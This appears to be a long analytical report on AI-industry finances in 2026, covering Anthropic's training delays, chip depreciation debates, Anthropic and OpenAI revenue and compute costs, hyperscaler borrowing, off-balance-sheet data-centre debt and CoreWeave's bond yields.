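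Anthropic has unilaterally delayed some of its work. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, reports that the company put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research aimed at developing more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

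If a laboratory produced a much stronger model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8% of the cycle, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up a third to a half. But the laboratory could keep using its previous model during the wait, so it would lose only the new model's extra speed. If the new model made research 20% faster, a laboratory that waited 90 days would do about 15 days' less research than a rival that did not wait. This loss grows as AI takes over more of the work.

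The newsletter mainly objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. Outsiders never saw the original training date, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's share prospectus reported a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Mowshowitz notes that the same prospectus said Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

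Voluntary limits lasting a few weeks would barely affect the capability scores for 2027. A law that applied to every laboratory or an agreed ceiling on loss could have a larger effect, but both need cooperation between companies competing for customers and money. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for racing towards superintelligence in the hope of setting an example, because this gives others a reason to race too.

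### Why a better model may not sell better

Even if none of these factors slows progress, higher scores may not increase sales. A customer on a $20 monthly subscription pays $20 whether the model scores 160 or 174. A better model brings in more revenue only if it attracts new customers, leads existing ones to use it more, or lets the company raise its prices. All of these depend on what rivals offer and on whether the improvement helps with work people want done.

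GPT-6.2 Astra has a far lower pretraining loss than GPT-5.2, and Mowshowitz considers it more intelligent than its predecessors. But he found it worse than them in many of the ways that make a model useful, and in *AI #197* he writes that he still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. This is one reviewer's experience, although he tests many models and has no obvious reason to avoid OpenAI's.

OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was about the same as two months earlier, despite the new model. Large customers often take months to switch, so it is too soon to call GPT-6.2 a commercial failure. The model may also become more useful without another pretraining run, since OpenAI can change its behaviour through further reinforcement learning. Until customers notice a difference, though, OpenAI has to pay for the better model out of roughly the same revenue.

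## Whether revenue is growing fast enough to pay for the computing

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. They do not need to earn it all back within the year, because the chips and buildings will last longer. A year's AI revenue is therefore best compared with a year's share of the cost.

### How much revenue a year's spending needs

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), a paper on whether AI is in a financial bubble, gives a simple condition for a cloud company to get its money back:

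AI revenue ≥ capex / L + operating costs + r × K

Here L is the equipment's useful life in years, K is the capital invested in it, and r is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require.

Applying this requires splitting the $730 billion between chips, which age quickly, and buildings, which last longer. About 60% of Alphabet's capital spending in the second quarter went on servers and 40% on data centres and networking, according to an example in *FinanceHarness* (2026), a paper about AI research agents. If all four companies divide their spending this way, they will spend about $438 billion on servers and $292 billion on the rest.

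The table spreads the second amount over 20 years and the servers over six or three years. It adds a 10% return on half of the original investment, since on average about half is still unrecovered over the equipment's life. Electricity and other running costs are about 6% of the servers' price each year, a rate taken from one investor's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip. All amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

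| | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 73.0 | 146.0 |
| Buildings, power equipment and networking | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Return on capital | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| Running costs | 26.9 | 26.9 |
| Total cost of computing | 151.0 | 224.0 |
| Sales needed at a 50% gross margin | 302.0 | 448.0 |

At a gross margin of 50%, computing takes half of revenue, leaving the other half for staff, marketing, tax and profit. Anthropic's accounts suggest that a 50% margin is about right, because the company spent 58% of its revenue on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and made a small operating loss.

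The share of spending that goes on servers matters less than how long the chips last. If servers took three-quarters of the money, close to the share Microsoft spends on short-lived equipment, the sales needed would be about $340 billion if the chips lasted six years and $520 billion if they lasted three.

*Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) estimates that about 75% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending is for AI. On that basis, paying for the 2026 spending would take about $225 billion of AI sales a year if the chips last six years, or $335 billion if they last three.

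But these sums cover only one year's purchases, and AI sales must also pay for the equipment bought in 2024 and 2025, when the four companies spent roughly $230 billion and $380 billion. If chips last six years and the same 75% share applies, paying for all three years of purchases would take about $415 billion of AI sales a year. J.P. Morgan Asset Management estimated that a 10% return on current AI investments would take $650 billion a year, or $35 a month from every iPhone user.

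*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) is much more optimistic. It estimates that a data centre full of Nvidia's latest server racks pays for itself in about a year at on-demand prices, the rates for customers who rent without a long contract. Large customers usually pay less. And if a laboratory pays its rent with investors' money, the data centre's owner can recover its investment long before the industry has earned anything from users.

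### How long the chips last

In the table, chips that last three years instead of six raise the necessary sales by almost half. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that cloud companies were overestimating how long their equipment would last. Nvidia brings out better chips every two or three years, yet the companies spread the cost of servers over five or six. According to The Dig, an accounting newsletter, Burry estimated that this would understate the industry's depreciation, the yearly charge for ageing equipment, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. That is about $59 billion a year, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together made $115 billion of operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

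The companies choose these lives themselves, and they do not agree. Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, collected them from annual reports:

| Company | Life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some | Shortened some from six to five in 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Lengthened most to 5.5 in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None reported |
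| Microsoft | Two to six years | None reported |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Lengthened from five in 2023 |

Amazon and Meta made opposite changes on 1 January 2025. Amazon cited the faster pace of AI development, and its change reduced its 2025 profit by $1.0 billion. Meta's change increased its 2025 profit by $2.59 billion.

Nvidia replied to Burry in a memo to analysts, arguing that customers still make heavy use of its A100 chips, released in 2020. The record of older chips supports this. Google Cloud retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight (Zeoli, 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*). In one American research cluster, fewer than 1% of the A100 and H100 chips needed replacing each year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that even an H100 was worth more than a year earlier, because computing power was still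 scarce (quoted in Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness*).

According to Webull, Burry answered, "Just because something is used does not mean it is profitable". He compared old chips to old planes that airlines keep for Thanksgiving and Christmas but that earn very little.

Rental prices are a better test of this than utilisation. Zeoli reports that an A100 now rents for between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run. The six-year-old chip therefore still makes an operating profit, although its rent has fallen by about 18% a year.

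Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network. If customers rented it 70% of the time at market prices, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. Its owner would have recovered the cost well before the end of the second year.

Later buyers depend much more on their chips lasting a long time. In October 2025 a one-year contract for an H100 cost only $1.70 an hour. At that price, the same chip would earn about $8,000 a year and need five years to recover $40,000, before any return to investors. By March 2026 the price had risen to $2.35, which shortens the payback period to a little over three years. With Burry's three-year life, some buyers would lose money and others would make a good profit, depending on when they bought.

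The accounts can also make profits look better than they are even when the assumed life is correct. In Zeoli's model, an H100 earns half of its lifetime income in two years, but the usual accounting method spreads its cost evenly over six. New chips therefore look more profitable than old ones, and a company that is growing quickly owns mostly new chips. Depreciation is 29% of a fleet's net cash in the model when the fleet grows by 75% a year, and 40% when it stops growing. The company's profit margin falls by about ten percentage points when growth stops, even though the chips do the same work.

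At Alphabet, for example, much of the cost has yet to be deducted from profit. Its depreciation rose by 49% over a year to $8.4 billion in the third quarter, while its capital spending more than doubled to $51.4 billion, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). If Alphabet kept spending at this rate and put 60% into servers that last six years, depreciation on servers alone would reach about $31 billion a quarter, or about three-quarters of the whole company's present operating profit.

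### Anthropic's sales and costs

Anthropic has come closest to showing that AI sales can grow this fast. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express (2026). Computing and infrastructure cost 55% of revenue, down from 201%. In *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Zinner (2026) explains that Anthropic had committed to its computing capacity in advance, so its costs did not rise in proportion when sales jumped.

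The improvement did not continue in the third quarter. The table combines the half-year figures with those in *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72% | −1.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% | +1.0 |
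| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% | −0.6 |

Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its computing costs by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of short-term capacity, which costs more than capacity booked years ahead. If that is right, the margin should recover as cheaper long-term capacity arrives.

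Anthropic's computing bill gives a rough target for its sales. The company has to pay $69.8 billion under its purchase and lease contracts in the 12 months from September 2026. If all of this counted as a running cost and computing stayed at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need sales of $120 billion over those 12 months. Its annualised revenue reached $81 billion in October (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*). Growth of about 7% a month from there would be enough, and Anthropic grew at close to that rate between July and October.

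Anthropic has warned that its growth may slow sharply. Mowshowitz attributes the weaker third quarter partly to disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is close to saturation. Anthropic's later commitments require hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue, so its revenue must keep growing beyond $120 billion.

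### Customers who spend more but can leave

Existing customers have supplied much of the growth. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year ago now spend about nine times as much in total as they did then, even counting those who have left as spending zero.

The retention figure does not measure how many customers are satisfied. Suppose ten customers each spent $100 last year. If nine leave and the tenth now spends $9,000, retention is still 900%. The starting amounts were also small, since Claude Code was seven months old in September 2025.

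The growth appears fairly broad. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900, and about 250 now spend at least $10 million, according to Financial Express. The Indian Express reports that customers outside the five largest provided 79% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 64% in the first.

Most of Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. About 80% of its revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, and many have no long-term contract. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic's revenue in the previous three months.

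Customers sometimes leave because Anthropic starts to compete with them. Sacra gives the example of Spellbook, which sells AI for reviewing contracts. Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product.

Anthropic may also have to turn some customers away. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. That revenue, $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, was more than Anthropic's operating loss. According to Mint (2026), these customers probably include other AI laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers.

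### OpenAI's missed target

OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed flat at about $50 billion through November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to Hindustan Times. This implies an outlook of about $62 billion. Sales surged after the release of GPT-6 in September, but neither consumers nor businesses then increased their spending as much as OpenAI expected.

If OpenAI starts 2027 with annualised revenue of $50 billion, its sales have to grow by about 11% a month to reach the $105 billion it has projected for the year. At that rate, its annualised revenue would be about $175 billion by December. If sales instead stay flat until the end of March, they have to grow by about 18% a month for the rest of the year.

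That is possible, since Anthropic grew faster than this in early 2026. But Anthropic was much smaller then and was selling a product that many programmers had just discovered. OpenAI has over a billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing. It can raise revenue by persuading more of them to subscribe, selling more to businesses, or earning more from advertising, which brings in about $3 billion a year so far.

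About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to one supplier, Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A small change in Microsoft's prices could therefore affect OpenAI's gross margin more than a large change in subscriber numbers.

### Why the headline figures mislead

Journalists often compare OpenAI and Anthropic by annualised revenue, which is easy to misread. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, both companies multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds monthly subscriptions multiplied by 12.

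In October OpenAI expected to book about $35 billion of revenue for 2026, half the $70 billion in annualised revenue it hoped to reach by December, according to Wallstreetcn's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. Anthropic booked about $4.6 billion in 2025, when its annualised revenue was over $9 billion. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, compared focusing on annualised revenue to studying a kindergartner's report card.

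Anthropic and OpenAI also count sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists Amazon's cut as an expense, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes. If the customer instead buys $100 of OpenAI's models through Microsoft, OpenAI records only its own share, about $20. Accountants allow the first method if the seller controls the product and is responsible to the customer, and the second if it acts more like an agent.

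According to *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue in April 2026 would have been up to $8 billion higher if it had counted revenue the way Anthropic does. That difference was enough to reverse the two companies' ranking by revenue at the time.

The difference has probably grown since, because cloud companies now handle 48% of Anthropic's sales. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Without that increase, its revenue for the half-year would be about $13.6 billion instead of $16.3 billion, and computing would take 66% of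 it instead of 55%. If the fees took the same share in October, the $81 billion would be about $68 billion, still well above OpenAI's $50 billion.

The larger figure is more useful, though, for judging whether AI can pay for its data centres, because the cloud companies keep the difference and own many of the data centres. Anthropic's $81 billion, OpenAI's $50 billion and perhaps $8 billion more for OpenAI's sales through Microsoft come to about $140 billion, a third of the $415 billion that three years of purchases require. Google, Microsoft and Meta also earn money from AI in their own products, but they do not publish figures that show how much of the gap this fills.

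Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 far overstates its operating loss, which was $693 million. Most of the difference was a $72.4 billion charge on convertible notes and similar investments, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026).

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $10 and can exchange the loan for 1% of its shares. If the company's value rises from $1,000 to $3,000, the investor's claim is worth $30, so the company records a loss of $20. This loss comes from the rise in the company's value, and the company has paid out no cash. The older shareholders do lose out, since they will own a smaller part of the company, but the loss does not use up money that Anthropic needs for chips. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash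 in the first nine months of the year.

### Falling prices and cheaper rivals

Revenue also depends on what the laboratories can charge. Anthropic's list prices per million tokens are $2 for input and $10 for output with Sonnet 5.5, $4 and $20 with Opus 5.5, and $10 and $50 with Fable 5.1. A programming task that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $0.60 with Sonnet, $1.20 with Opus or $3.00 with Fable. If Sonnet becomes good enough for work that used to need Fable, Anthropic loses 80% of the revenue from that task without cutting any price.

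Anthropic has also cut prices. It estimated that the cuts lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to Sacra. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown.

If a laboratory cuts its prices by 20%, usage has to rise by 25% to keep revenue the same. AI agents make this plausible because they call a model many times while they read files, run code and check their work. But 25% more usage also needs 25% more computing, so the laboratory can keep the same revenue and still lose money on the price cut unless the model becomes cheaper to run.

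Open-weight models limit how much the laboratories can charge. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, instead of relying entirely on Claude. American companies such as Fireworks run the newer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and promise not to keep customers' data, which removes two common objections to Chinese models. OpenAI has also cut prices aggressively. In one week in August, its cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth.

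Microsoft is encouraging its customers to economise. It has released several lower-cost models and lets users of its Copilot agent switch between models, because businesses are struggling with the rising cost of AI, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. Such economising hurts Anthropic and OpenAI more than Microsoft, which still rents out the computing.

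### Whether customers get their money's worth

Customers will keep paying only if AI is worth more to them than it costs. The ninefold rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers is good evidence that many of them think it is, because most can stop at any time. It is weaker evidence that they are right, since a company may spend more because its rivals do or because its programmers like the tools. Some customers also resell Claude inside their own products, and if they charge less for it than they pay Anthropic, their investors cover the difference.

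Individual successes can be large. The accounting firm PwC says it cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. But PwC also sells Claude to its clients, and the figure does not show how much money the insurer saved.

The best-known evidence on the other side is *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its main finding was that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The group reviewed about 300 public AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 managers at industry conferences.

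The 95% failure figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. It covers only AI tools made for a specific task, and it counts organisations that never tried one as failures. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into regular use with a clear benefit, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use. The sample was small, the managers were not randomly selected, and many projects may have needed longer to show a profit. The group behind the report was also developing technology for AI agents, which the report recommended as a remedy.

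The study is also old for this industry. The group finished its research in June 2025, before GPT-5 and well before the agents that now account for most of Anthropic's growth. It is still a useful warning that companies can buy AI long before they know how to use it.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, estimates how much time generative AI saves across the American workforce. In a national survey from late 2024, workers who used it reported saving 5.4% of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. The economists calculated that this could raise productivity, or output per hour of work, by about 1.1%.

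In an economy of about $32 trillion, 1.1% is worth roughly $350 billion a year. This is close to the $415 billion of sales that the data centres need, and since 2024 the models have improved and more people use them. Customers in other countries pay too. But buyers will not pay as much as the full benefit is worth to them. If they kept two-thirds of it, $415 billion of sales would require a benefit of about $1.2 trillion a year worldwide.

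The estimate also relies on workers' own judgement of how much time they save, and a saved hour adds nothing to output if the worker does not use it for more work. National productivity figures measure output directly but cannot isolate AI's effect. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2019, and the rate often changed by a percentage point or more between years. If AI raised output per hour by a total of 1% over several years, the gain would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars but would be hard to distinguish from that variation.

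## Whether the spending can be financed when investors grow cautious

AI sales do not yet cover the cost of the data centres. For years the largest technology companies paid the difference with profits from their older businesses. In 2026 those profits stopped being enough for most of them, so they now also depend on lenders and new shareholders, who may decide to stop funding them.

### From profits to outside money

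Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of about -$45 billion between July and September 2026, according to Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing the Financial Times. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left after capital spending. The 2026 quarter was Meta's first with negative free cash flow since it went public in 2012. The table shows free cash flow in billions of dollars.

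| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | Share of capex that operations did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −33.5 | about 43% |
| Alphabet | −9.1 | 18% |
| Meta | −2.1 | 6% |
| Microsoft | +18.6 | none |

Microsoft's position is partly a matter of timing, because its capex includes long leases that it pays for over several years.

Amazon publishes free cash flow only over twelve months. The twelve-month figure was minus $42.4 billion, compared with plus $14.8 billion a year earlier. If the quarterly figure is right, about four-fifths of the year's outflow came in the last three months.

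A $5.2 billion payment towards an old European Commission fine made Alphabet's quarter look worse than it was, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). But the company had also burned $5.9 billion in the previous quarter, its first quarter of negative free cash flow in 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

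Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter, as Rijo reports. Together, these sales raised four and a half times its shortfall. It ended September with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, so it can wait to raise more if investors demand too high a return.

In the first nine months of the year, five hyperscalers sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe (LaC News24, 2026). By early November, Goldman Sachs put hyperscalers' debt issuance for the year at $296 billion, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. AI shares were already falling by 29 October, but lenders were still willing to buy bonds, and five AI-related sales had raised $67 billion since that date.

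Bank of America expects the hyperscalers to spend up to $1,163 billion on capex in 2027, about $163 billion more than the trillion dollars it assumes their operations will bring in. If their operations brought in 10% less, the shortfall would grow by more than 60%, to $263 billion.

Goldman expects hyperscalers to issue $440 billion of debt in 2027 and expects another $300 billion of borrowing for individual projects. That is much more than the shortfall, but companies also borrow to repay old bonds or, like Alphabet, to build up reserves. The hyperscalers can afford the interest. At 7%, $440 billion would cost about $31 billion a year, while Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon made $115 billion of operating profit in the third quarter.

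Other companies will ask the same investors for money. SpaceX plans to increase its capital spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. Bank of America expects total AI-related borrowing to reach $685 billion in 2027 and then fall to $531 billion in 2028.

### What the laboratories have promised to pay

Much of this borrowing relies on two customers. OpenAI accounts for about $750 billion of the backlogs of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Anthropic listed $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases in a later version of its prospectus, according to Mint.

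Earlier totals for Anthropic were lower mainly because they covered less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the October prospectus, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. The $900.9 billion also includes some commitments unrelated to computing, and perhaps contracts that Anthropic signed after October. It leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion of contracts without a fixed dollar amount, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

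Only about half of the $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030. That is still roughly $105 billion a year, more than Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion in October.

If Anthropic's sales fell, the amount it would still have to pay would depend on its contracts. Kahn reports that it owes much of the money regardless of how much computing it uses. Such "take-or-pay" contracts are the firmest kind. Other payments depend on the supplier finishing its work, since a tenant does not normally owe rent on an unfinished data centre. Anthropic can also cancel some contracts, such as its agreement with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion. If the $900.9 billion includes that whole agreement, about 13% of the total comes from a contract Anthropic can cancel.

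OpenAI's commitments are harder to check. It has postponed its stock-market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, so investors do not yet have a prospectus like Anthropic's. The $750 billion covers contracts with three suppliers. OpenAI's plan to spend $856 billion on compute between 2026 and 2030 covers all its suppliers but may include capacity it has not yet ordered. Critics also doubt some of its spending promises because they are non-binding, so the supplier could not demand payment if OpenAI changed its mind.

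Anthropic is trying to make its income as predictable as its costs. It offers businesses lower token prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum payment. At the end of September, such contracts covered $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than 2% of what Anthropic had promised to pay its suppliers.

### When a supplier invests in its customer

Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are an example of circular financing:

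1. Amazon invests billions of dollars in Anthropic.
2. Anthropic agrees to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon by April 2036.
3. Amazon adds the contract to its backlog and builds data centres to fulfil it.
4. As Anthropic uses the data centres, Amazon records its payments as AWS sales.
5. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, Amazon also records a profit on its stake.

Gains on its stake in Anthropic can distort Amazon's results. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on the stake, and its net income was $21.2 billion. A year later, its operating profit was 61% higher, but its net income had fallen slightly, mainly because it had no similar gain.

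Supplier finance is common in other industries. A tractor maker may lend a farmer the price of a tractor, and the sale is sound if the farmer repays the loan from the harvest. If the farmer has no land and can repay only by borrowing more from the tractor maker, the company has reported a sale to someone who cannot pay for it.

By this test, Anthropic's computing purchases are fairly sound so far. In the first nine months of 2026 it had $33 billion of revenue and spent about $19 billion on computing, so customers' payments covered it. OpenAI's purchases depend more on investors. In the third quarter its operating loss was slightly larger than its revenue, so investors' money covered about half of its costs. One of those investors is Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses.

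Suppliers are also helping companies with plenty of customers raise money. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's plan to issue $95 billion of securities, according to Finance.ua. Meta can repay investors out of its advertising income, but it might have ordered fewer chips if it had needed to raise all the money itself.

Outsiders can't easily tell how large that effect is. In November the European Central Bank repeated the IMF's warning that such deals "inflate the expected revenues" of the companies involved (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

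Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, counted more than $100 billion of stakes that hyperscalers and chipmakers hold in AI laboratories and cloud start-ups, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*. That is only about 6% of the $1.65 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend, so suppliers alone cannot sustain the spending. Their investments may do more harm by misleading other investors. A pension fund might take Nvidia's investment in a laboratory as a sign of confidence, although Nvidia expects to get much of the money back in orders.

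### How data-centre debt stays off the balance sheet

Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a separate company (a special purpose vehicle). Lichtenberg reports that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the vehicle, which kept all the debt off Meta's balance sheet. The bonds were rated A+ and yielded 6.58%.

As usual with such vehicles, the bondholders rely on Meta's promise to rent the building. If the vehicle borrowed the whole $27 billion at 6.58%, the rent would have to cover about $1.8 billion of interest a year and repay the debt. Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability only when it can start using the building. Until then, investors have to look for the promise in the notes to its accounts.

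Even after the building opens, the company's balance sheet may not include the whole obligation. If the company signs a four-year lease with an option to renew, it may record only four years of rent, although the bonds that financed the building run for 20. To protect the bondholders, the company can offer a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if it leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed amount. If it guarantees $20 billion and the building is worth $14 billion when it leaves, it owes $6 billion. The company would be most likely to leave during a glut of computing capacity, when the building would also be worth least.

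The Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not yet begun and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees at seven large technology companies. The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026 at eight companies, including Anthropic. According to Protos, this was almost four times as much as a year earlier.

These totals overstate the danger. A company that has promised to buy $10 billion of chips will receive chips that it can use or rent out. The totals may also count the same computing twice. If Anthropic promises to rent capacity from Amazon, and Amazon promises to buy Nvidia's chips to provide it, the ECB's total includes both promises.

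The timing of the payments is a more serious problem. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, an account of the ECB's review, explains that the debt often lasts longer than the chips it pays for. Construction delays add to the problem because interest builds up before any rent arrives. Goldman Sachs estimates that local moratoriums could affect 45% of planned US data-centre capacity.

Investors have started to demand higher interest on hyperscalers' bonds than on bonds from other companies with the same credit rating, especially for long-term bonds. The ECB thinks investors may regard the hyperscalers' ratings as too generous. It expects the hidden debt to appear gradually on companies' balance sheets and their ratings to worsen if AI earnings disappoint.

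### How a loss of confidence spreads

Suppose a neocloud has borrowed $10 billion at 8% to build a data centre that earns $1.2 billion a year after running costs. It pays $800 million a year in interest and has $400 million left. When the loan falls due, nervous lenders agree to renew it only at 16%. The interest doubles to $1.6 billion, leaving the company $400 million short each year even though it has lost no customers. To keep its interest at $800 million, it would have to repay $5 billion, half of the loan.

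The neocloud also has to reconsider its next data centre. A project that earns 12% a year on its cost makes money if the company borrows at 8% but loses money at 16%, so at the higher rate the company postpones it and cancels an order for $6 billion of chips. If the chipmaker would have kept half of that as profit, its earnings fall by $3 billion. If investors value the chipmaker at 20 times its earnings and expect the lost business never to return, its market value falls by $60 billion. The chipmaker then has less money to invest in neoclouds, and its guarantees are worth less to their lenders. Those lenders charge the next borrower more interest, and the cycle starts again.

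Lower share prices also make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. Alphabet's shares were about 35% lower in late November than in the middle of the year, according to CNA (2026). At that price, the company would have to sell about 54% more shares to raise the same amount.

The cycle can begin outside the AI industry. Inflation and government borrowing have pushed up interest rates generally, and in late November the US government was paying 4.82% to borrow for ten years. Derek Halpenny, an analyst at the bank MUFG, told The Irish Times that higher interest rates were undermining confidence in how companies are financing the AI expansion.

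A company with long-term, fixed-rate debt has some protection, because it pays the old rate until the debt falls due. The cycle can also run in the other direction: cheaper credit lets companies build more, which raises chipmakers' earnings and makes the next loan look safer. In June 2026 the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a data centre that CoreWeave would use, down from 10% the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026).

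### CoreWeave's bonds

CoreWeave is especially vulnerable because it spends much more than it earns. It planned capital spending of $35 billion to $39 billion for 2026 but expects revenue of about $13 billion. For the third quarter it forecast $860 million to $940 million in interest and $200 million to $260 million in adjusted operating profit, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026), a German article for investors.

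The bonds CoreWeave sold in June yielded 9.675% at first and about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The yield on its bonds due in 2031 reached almost 18% on 25 November.

CoreWeave pays $9.75 a year on each $100 it borrowed through those bonds. The 18% yield is the annual return for someone who buys a bond from another investor for about $75, if CoreWeave makes every payment. That yield is a good guide to what CoreWeave would have to pay on a new bond of the same kind.

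The price of default insurance is a rough guide to how likely investors think a company is to default. In early November, insurance cost about 11.6% of the insured amount each year for CoreWeave, 3% for Oracle and 1.4% for Nvidia. If lenders expected to recover 40 cents of each dollar in a default, CoreWeave's price would imply about a 19% chance of default each year (11.6% divided by 0.6). Investors probably think the chance is lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking on the risk.

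CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November that the company would not sell unsecured bonds at these yields and did not need to, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave’s Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load*. ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026) reports that the company expects customers to prepay about $9 billion over three months. That would cover about a quarter of its planned spending for 2026. But customers who pay early will pay less later, so CoreWeave is using some of its future income.

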